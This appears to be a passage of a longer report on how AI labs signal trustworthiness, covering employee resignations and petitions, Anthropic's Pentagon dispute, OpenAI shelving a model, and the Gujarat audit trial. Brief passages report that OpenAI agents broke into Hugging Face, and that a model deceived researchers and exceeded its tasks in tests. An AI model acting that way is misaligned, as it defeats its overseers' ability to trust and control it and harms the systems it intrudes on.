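A post can become more persuasive as it spreads. People judge a claim partly by how easily they can remember hearing it, so each repetition makes it seem more plausible, and more people repeat it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

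A related process, the information cascade, can happen even if everybody reasons sensibly. Suppose people judge one after another whether a warning is serious, and each person's private judgment is right 60% of the time. The first two say it is serious. The third privately disagrees, but sees two opinions against one and goes along with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a million endorsements may reflect the judgment of only two people. If the warning isn't serious, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two are both wrong and everybody follows them.

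Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the 169 million views about whether Coxon was right. They can learn more from the replies by Hubinger and Marks, who were reporting their own beliefs and didn't need to copy anybody.

The resignations are too few and too different from one another for anyone to say how much each cause contributed. Timing seems to have mattered most, confirmation probably helped, and the lost shares mattered mainly to people who were already paying attention.

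### Marketing, or sincere and mistaken

Huamani (2026) noted in *'Gambling with our lives'* that sceptics have long seen talk of catastrophe as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Critics in Axios added that frightening the government could bring regulation that protects the biggest companies from competition. Anthropic had a lot to gain from looking powerful in September because it was preparing a share sale that could value it at nearly $2 trillion.

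This explains Coxon's conduct poorly, because he had given up his stake in Anthropic and was asking for measures that would hurt its business. It explains somewhat better why the company let its staff talk so freely, though a marketing department would probably not have chosen the sentence about having no plan.

Lambert's objection is more serious. He thinks Coxon is sincere but puts the chance of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing". He worries more about disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He also thinks people at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment.

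People who fear AI may also be more likely to apply to Anthropic. If so, the fear there partly reflects whom the company hires, and outsiders shouldn't count each frightened employee as separate evidence of danger. Hiring would be less likely to explain why the same people grew more afraid over time. Axios' journalists had been talking to dozens of insiders for months and found them "increasingly spooked", but admitted that readers had no way to validate such vague warnings.

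### A petition that employers supported

On July 28, six weeks before Coxon resigned, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a gentler statement that soon had more than 1,300 signers. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

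Signing was unlikely to get anybody into trouble at the two companies with the most signatures. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous in the copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The anonymous signatories may have feared managers, journalists or online abuse.

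In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. These are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's employees on LinkedIn. Anthropic reported roughly 2,500 employees for June, less than half its LinkedIn figure, so the true share there was probably nearer 22%.

For specialists, this was useful evidence that concern about automated research extended well beyond safety teams, but it was less useful for judging how frightened the signers were. Mowshowitz praised the drafting because it left out the full scope of the threat, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, called it "softpedaling". The statement opens with the claim that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed",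 and Soares thought engineers would sound absurd if they wrote that way about a bridge they thought might collapse.

This is about as close as outsiders can get to checking Coxon's claim that insiders soften their language in public. The wording had to suit more than a thousand people and their employers, so it came out milder than what many of them believed. That can happen without anyone being dishonest. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, separately compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

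Some policymakers responded to the mild version. Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey congressman, backed it a week later and called for mandatory rules. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. Coxon's posts then drew responses from people who had said less about it. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning as support for a bill he was already working on to pause AI development.

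### Leaving or staying

More people left after Coxon. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's opinion matters especially to specialists, because they rely on the kind of report he was in charge of. But outsiders would need to know what he saw to check his judgment.

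On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The usual reply is that someone less careful will replace those who leave. Benton described former colleagues who feel trapped between that outcome and taking part in enormous harm.

The strength of this answer depends on the job. If a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who made its models more powerful, and even a reckless replacement may take months to find. If someone who tests safeguards leaves, the company may still release its models on schedule, but with worse safeguards. A safeguards tester therefore has a better reason to stay, provided managers act on the test results.

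Employees who stay can also keep outsiders better informed. Hubinger could describe the current state of Anthropic's alignment work because he was still doing it, while a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months. If every worried employee took Bengio's advice, none would be left inside to confirm the next warning.

Researchers who stay at AI labs have salaries, shares and friendships that make it easier to conclude that staying is right. They may also have to be careful about what they publish. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he noted that he had shown the post to its communications staff first, though he was speaking only for himself. Benton partly escaped these pressures by moving to METR, where he can use what he knows to check the companies from outside. He argued that an AI company could lose control of its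 systems without the public knowing, and wanted companies to report near-misses and submit to independent assessments.

### Believing the danger without trusting the companies

Coxon and his colleagues appear to have made the danger more believable, at least to politicians and journalists, but that doesn't mean anyone trusted the companies more. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the confirmations with anger. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he was appalled that people who do believe it keep building them. He thought a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products would be "a good start".

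A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two opinions can separate. Suppose an outsider sees a 20% chance that AI is gravely dangerous. Senior staff would publicly admit to fearing extinction with probability 0.60 if it is, and 0.30 if it isn't, since worried people seek out these jobs. After the admission, the chance of grave danger is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%.

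Now suppose the same outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab is careful, and hears its alignment lead say that the lab has no plan. If the outsider thinks careful labs are more likely to let staff speak frankly, they might put the chance of hearing this at 40% from a careful lab and 20% from a careless one. The chance that this lab is careful then rises to 46%. If the outsider instead thinks a careful lab would either have a plan or stop, they might put those figures at 10% and 20%, and the chance falls to 18%. Both interpretations are reasonable, and both leave the estimate of the danger at 33%.

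In Petersen's vaccine experiments, people trusted health authorities more after hearing bad news from them. Hubinger may have gained personal credibility in the same way. But the health authorities were describing a risk that people could decline, while Anthropic's staff were describing one that their employer was helping to create for everybody.

Polls can't yet show which reaction was more common. The Quinnipiac poll that found widespread distrust of AI leaders came out three weeks after Coxon resigned, but no pollster seems to have asked the same trust question just before and soon after September 8.

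Even between two matched polls of 1,500 people each, with distrust at about 74%, a change of less than about three percentage points could easily be chance. Coxon might not have caused a larger change either, because OpenAI had released a much more capable model five days before he resigned and announced a mathematical breakthrough on the day itself, and Amodei published his essay that weekend. The polls could at least show whether fear of AI and trust in the companies had moved in the same direction.

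Researchers could isolate the effect of the confirmations by randomly assigning people to read Coxon's posts alone, the posts with Hubinger's reply, the posts with Anthropic's official statement, or nothing. They would then ask participants separately about the danger and about the company. By now, however, they would have trouble finding participants who hadn't heard the story.

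## Two companies accept a loss: a military contract and a shelved model

Jacob Coxon alone bore the loss when he gave up his shares. In 2026, two AI companies also gave something up. Anthropic refused terms that the US military demanded and lost government business as a result. OpenAI cancelled a model weeks before its planned release. Outsiders could learn more from these decisions than from a resignation, because they have to decide whether to trust the company, although a company also has more ways than an individual to recover the money it loses.

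### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

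The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out about a breach.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits.

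Amodei refused two days later, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but thought current AI was too unreliable to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied Claude was a danger and the other implied it was essential.

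At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

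### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its one remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was "trust".

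The appeals court in Washington ruled on the other law on September 25, siding with the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would grant the request.

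A company that gives up a contract over a principle shows that it will sometimes put its own judgment above its customer's. That may reassure voters who worry about surveillance, but it gives the military a reason to buy elsewhere. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, raised the military's concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

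Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities. Their support is better evidence than praise from Anthropic's own staff because they were helping a competitor, and OpenAI had just signed a Pentagon contract.

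### What the refusal cost

Trump and Hegseth announced the penalty themselves, so outsiders didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word that it had suffered a loss. The size of the loss is much harder to verify. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September the company was saying the designation had already cost it billions.

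A company asking a judge for urgent help has reason to predict heavy losses. Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. That statement and the court forecast may both have been sincere, because Amodei was describing the narrow terms of the formal letter, while the forecast assumed the much wider ban Hegseth had announced online. Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban within a month. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

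The strength of the signal, though, depends more on what Anthropic expected on February 26 than on what it eventually lost. Hegseth had already threatened the designation, so Amodei knew he was risking far more than one contract.

Anthropic also gained customers. On February 28, the day after the blacklisting, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Hours after Anthropic's talks failed, OpenAI had agreed to let the military put its models to "any lawful use". Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps, found that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% in one day. Anthropic said in early March that its free users had grown by more than 60% since January and its paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past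 ChatGPT on iOS*.

The dispute doesn't explain all of that growth. 9to5Mac noted that Claude had already entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, after a Super Bowl ad campaign about OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The jump to first place came so soon after the blacklisting that the dispute almost certainly caused much of it, but the subscription figures include the effects of both the dispute and the campaign. ChatGPT also stayed ahead of Claude on Android.

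By a rough calculation, the publicity could plausibly have brought in enough subscribers to replace the contract's revenue, but probably not enough to offset the full ban that Hegseth had threatened. A basic Claude subscription at $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so matching the contract's maximum annual value would take about 417,000 extra subscribers. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million. ChatGPT, by far the larger product, had about 50 million subscribers at the time.

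### Would a careless company have refused?

Outsiders could best judge whether a careless company would also have refused by watching two companies face the same choice, and this case came close. OpenAI said it had made clear in its deal that domestic surveillance was unlawful under existing law. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that OpenAI later admitted the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions on intelligence agencies.

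OpenAI's choice doesn't prove it was careless, since its managers may have believed the law gave enough protection. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* similarly argued that if mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, Anthropic was making a show of fighting for a protection it already had. But that argument leaves out the records the government can legally buy, and no American law bans fully autonomous weapons.

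The refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will lose money to keep certain limits on how customers use its models. Publicity may have been part of the motive, since Anthropic could have expected its stand to be popular, but risking billions for publicity alone would have been reckless.

Accepting the loss of a military contract is much weaker evidence that Anthropic is careful about building dangerous models. On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, the company published the policy that withdrew its general promise to pause.

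### A memo to 2,000 colleagues

Within hours of the blacklisting, Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word memo. More than 2,000 people received it, according to The Decoder, and the news site The Information published it on March 4. Amodei called OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and described some of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's statements about it as "straight up lies". He called OpenAI's staff "gullible". He also claimed that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't given "dictator-style praise to Trump", as summarized in The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026).

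The memo annoyed people who had sided with Anthropic, including some who pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's limits. On March 5 Amodei apologized for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also denied that Anthropic had leaked it.

Amodei had said in February that a leader could be "entirely unfiltered" with trusted colleagues. His private memo to staff let outsiders compare the unfiltered version with the public one, and both said that Anthropic had held to its limits on principle. He wrote that OpenAI took the deal because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*. If the refusal had been a marketing plan, the memo would likely have contained some trace of it.

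This is useful but inconclusive evidence of sincerity. Anyone who writes to 2,000 people has to expect a leak, and Amodei also had to keep up morale on a bad day. His apology makes the memo harder to interpret. He may have written the memo in anger, or he may have softened his position in the apology because investors were pressing him to calm things down. Outsiders have little basis for deciding which of the two statements, made six days apart, was more candid.

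Government lawyers also used the leaked memo against Anthropic in Lin's court, although the record contained no sign that officials knew of it when they made the designation. Michael, who had called a deal "very close" on the morning of the leak, soon announced that there were no active negotiations. The memo may have ended the talks, but the designation letter arrived the same day, so the cause isn't clear. Any executive who followed the affair has a reason to write blander memos, much as members of the Federal Reserve's committee became more guarded once they expected outsiders to read their words.

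### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was under pressure before it cancelled anything, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and it didn't find out for a week. It then paused new training for two weeks and increased its monitoring, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI was holding back some work on models over safety concerns, while Anthropic insisted its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

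On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), and OpenAI confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

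Outsiders could check that the model didn't come out in October. They could also read the earlier safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI claimed to have an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. The cancellation fits that claim, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have come up with the idea of such a check only after cancelling the model.

But "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify what the bar was or how far the model fell below it. Outsiders without special access couldn't repeat the tests, and customers couldn't discover the faults because they never got the model. Anyone who suspected that the real reason was a disappointing product or a chip shortage, rather than alignment, would have had to rely on OpenAI and the newspapers' sources.

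OpenAI's loss is also uncertain, but it was probably modest. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the news, so it still had current products. Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers may have waited only a few weeks longer for an improved Astra. If engineers reused much of the work on the cancelled model, the loss was smaller still. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Outsiders can't measure the slowdown without the original schedule, and they have the same problem with Anthropic's six-week training delay.

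A careless company might have cancelled this model too. Suppose that releasing it on time would earn a company 100, in made-up units. If the model caused a serious incident, the company would lose 1,000 in lawsuits and customers, and other people would suffer harm worth 4,000. A careless company counts only its own loss, so it releases the model if

100 > (chance of an incident) × 1,000,

which means a chance below 10%. A careful company counts everybody's losses, 5,000 in all, and releases only if the chance is below 2%. Between 2% and 10%, a careful company holds the model back and a careless one releases it, so a cancellation is informative. Above 10%, both cancel, and outsiders learn nothing about which kind of company they are watching.

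A model that deceives its makers and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, another incident would have been extremely expensive for OpenAI, so the risk may well have been high enough that even a careless company would have shelved the model. Outsiders would need detailed test results to know whether the risk was that high.

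OpenAI could also have hoped to benefit from the news. It was preparing to sell shares, and canceling a model on safety grounds might reassure investors who worried about another break-in. But admitting that it had trained a deceptive model was embarrassing, and headlines about lying and cheating are bad publicity. The embarrassment makes OpenAI's account of the tests more believable, but it doesn't make the decision harder for a careful company than for a careless one, or the reverse.

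### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. It used Claude for safety research and didn't release it until March 2023. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* interpreted the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up early revenue to avoid speeding up the AI race. The paper classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

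The delay may have been expensive. ChatGPT became a household name during those months, and by February 2026 it had 900 million weekly users. Claude was still the 42nd most popular app in Apple's US store on February 8, 2026, just before the Super Bowl campaign took effect. Part of that gap probably comes from OpenAI's head start.

As a signal, however, the delay had serious weaknesses. Almost nobody outside the company knew about it at the time, and a company that quietly withholds a model looks the same as a company without one. Anthropic explained its restraint around the time it launched Claude, when the story could help sales. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic can't have known in 2022 how popular chatbots would become or that it was giving up a fortune by waiting.

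Other companies also held models back for ordinary commercial reasons. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because embarrassing answers could have damaged its reputation. Anthropic's restraint also didn't last, as it soon began competing to build the most capable models. CSET could reasonably reply that a later change of course doesn't make the original act insincere. But outsiders would have found the delay a poor guide to Anthropic's future conduct.

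OpenAI's cancellation at least became public within weeks of the planned release. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a clearer case of accepting a loss than either decision to withhold a model, because a hostile government confirmed both what the company had refused and the penalty it would face.

### Who was persuaded

On February 25, the day before Amodei's public refusal, Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults for ITIF (2026), a technology think tank. Sixty-seven percent said companies have a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products even when the government disagrees. Forty-seven percent considered penalizing Anthropic overreach, and 29% considered it necessary. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Republicans who knew of it were split, with 44% calling a penalty necessary and 39% calling it overreach. Two weeks later, nearly half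 of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

These people were taking sides in an argument, which doesn't show that they trusted Anthropic. Someone can dislike military surveillance and still think AI companies are reckless. The closest thing to a before-and-after measure is a set of figures that Digiday published from Pulsar, a firm that analyzes online conversation. On a scale of 0 to 100, Anthropic's score for positive coverage rose from 61.2 to 63.9 after the dispute, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. People who post about AI companies aren't a representative sample, but the uninstall figures also suggest that the episode hurt OpenAI's image more than it improved Anthropic's.

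The refusal also did not make Anthropic widely known, since most people in Laughlin's report, which includes polling from May, still had no opinion of it. The refusal clearly influenced some chatbot users, at least for a few weeks, but there is no good evidence that it changed how much the wider public trusts AI companies. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) presents the dispute as a sign of strained relations among the companies, the government and the public.

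Policymakers reacted more strongly, and the administration sided against Anthropic. Specialists at rival companies backed Anthropic on surveillance and weapons. Despite the refusal, the Center for AI Safety issued a statement in November against the risks Anthropic was taking.

OpenAI's cancellation had much less visible effect. Quinnipiac published its poll two days after the news, too soon to show any effect, and no other poll seems to have isolated one. The news didn't noticeably calm specialists either, since Bengio's call for staff to leave the labs came ten days later. Specialists were best able to appreciate a failed alignment test, but they would have had to see the results to know how much credit OpenAI deserved for acting on it.

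## An audit experiment in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the inspector

An outside auditor could have read the test results for OpenAI's cancelled model and told the public how badly it had failed. Whether anyone should believe that auditor depends partly on who hires and pays it. Four economists tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, by changing how pollution auditors got their work. Their trial is probably the strongest causal evidence on what makes an independent intermediary honest.

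### Auditors the factories chose

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a certified private firm to do the audit. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Most of the factories in the later trial were textile plants.

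Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, despite safeguards that were strict on paper. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

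Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The board barely used them, so manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### What the researchers changed

Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

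1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. That covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
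4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the second team's got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

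### Just below the limit

The clearest sign that auditors invented readings was in their figures for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit, while the second team found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit. The second row of the table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the researchers' estimates.

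| | Old system: auditors | Old system: second team | New system: auditors | New system: second team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to pick one slightly under the limit, because the factory then passes without looking suspiciously clean. A factory might also keep its pollution just under the limit to save money, but then the second team's readings would have clustered there too.

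Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by roughly 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from hiring more honest people.

Auditors made appointments, whereas the second team arrived unannounced, so a factory could have cleaned up just for the auditor's visit. Some of the 29% may therefore reflect these temporary cleanups. They can't easily explain the difference between the systems, though, because a factory that expected an honest auditor had more reason to clean up.

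### How much "compliant" was worth

Take 100 readings from factories under the old system. Going by the second team's results, 56 were within the limit and 44 were over it. Suppose the auditors correctly passed all 56. They also passed 29 of the 44, so the chance that a reading they called compliant really was compliant is

56 / (56 + 29) = 56 / 85 ≈ 66%.

Anyone who knew the average would have started at 56%, so the audit told them little. Under the new system, auditors passed only about 14% of the readings that were over the limit, which would be 6 of the 44. The chance becomes

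56 / (56 + 6) = 56 / 62 ≈ 90%.

Under the old system, a compliant factory was about 1.5 times as likely as a violating one to pass its audit, and under the new system about seven times as likely. These ratios understate the benefit to the regulator, which mostly needs to find violations. The old auditors would have reported 15 of the 44 violating factories, and the new ones 38.

### The effect on pollution

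About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

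The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases for readings less than 1.5 times the limit, so factories slightly over the limit could get an honest bad report and carry on as before.

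### From chimneys to AI models

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher fees would have achieved much without the second team, because auditors could have pocketed the extra money or passed it back to the factory. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the new system at once.

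Italy provides evidence on the choice of auditor alone. In 2011 it began replacing auditors appointed by mayors with auditors picked at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that municipalities' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved after the switch. The gains were largest where mayors had been most likely to have captured their auditors, and they were also larger where the new auditors had more expertise.

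Few people are qualified to audit a leading AI lab, which is a serious difficulty. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms at work in the trial's first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessments of AI companies, warns that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few. It still recommends moving away from payment by the audited company before the industry grows much further. It argues that a fee that doesn't depend on the findings isn't enough, because auditors may also fear losing future work or access. Any evaluator that needs a company's permission to get in, as METR does, faces that risk. The White House accord leaves AI companies to choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

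A few well-known AI auditors might have more to lose from a false report than dozens of obscure firms in Gujarat did. Duflo and colleagues accepted that reputation works better in a concentrated market, but thought recent American experience showed it wasn't reliable without a regulator.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. The rules in Gujarat fixed which pollutants to measure, and a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. There is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is, so two honest teams may disagree, and a bonus for matching the second team might only reward conventional opinions. Someone also has to decide what to examine. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which used the Gujarat result to argue for independent AI audits, criticized an audit of Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions.

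AI audits could still use parts of the Gujarat design, such as having a second team rerun a random sample of the first team's tests. This would catch invented evidence, but it wouldn't settle whether the model was safe enough to release. Even an accurate report may not change what a company does if no regulator will act on it. Gujarat's board was willing to act, and had cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories in the year before the trial.

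### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not agree until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. In 2019, however, 3ie found that board officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and that nobody was repeating the measurements on site. A former official said the board had adopted only the few suggestions that were "practicable".

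Gujarat therefore dropped the part of the system most likely to catch a lying auditor. A factory can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it can still offer a bribe to whichever auditor the software assigns. We can't tell from the trial how well this reduced version works.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the reforms but made no changes. In August 2025 the national government issued rules that create a profession of registered environmental auditors and, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, provide for random assignment. But companies may also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, as Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported.

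Three of the four economists also helped run a later trial in Surat. It covered 344 factories with monitoring devices that sent live particulate readings to the board. Half of the factories, chosen at random, joined a market in pollution permits. J-PAL reports that this half cut emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the others. Both groups had the devices, so the trial shows the effect of the market, not of replacing auditors with instruments.

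### Accurate audits and trusted audits

Duflo and colleagues didn't ask Ahmedabad residents whether they trusted the auditors, the board or the factories. The best evidence on whether auditing produces trust comes from audits of local governments and elections.

Starting in 2003, a Brazilian federal agency, the CGU, chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams to check how they had spent federal money. Barbabela (2024), in *Anti-corruption Audits and Citizens’ Trust in Audit and Auditee Institutions*, combined the lottery results with surveys of 1,602 people in 85 municipalities, 21 of which the CGU had already audited. People in audited municipalities did not trust their local government or the CGU more than people elsewhere did, and the estimates leaned towards less trust. Where an audit had exposed serious corruption, the CGU seemed to lose more trust than the local government,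 though corrupt municipalities may differ from others in many ways. The study was small and some of the surveys came years after the audits, so it could have missed a modest gain in trust. Some residents may never have heard of the audit.

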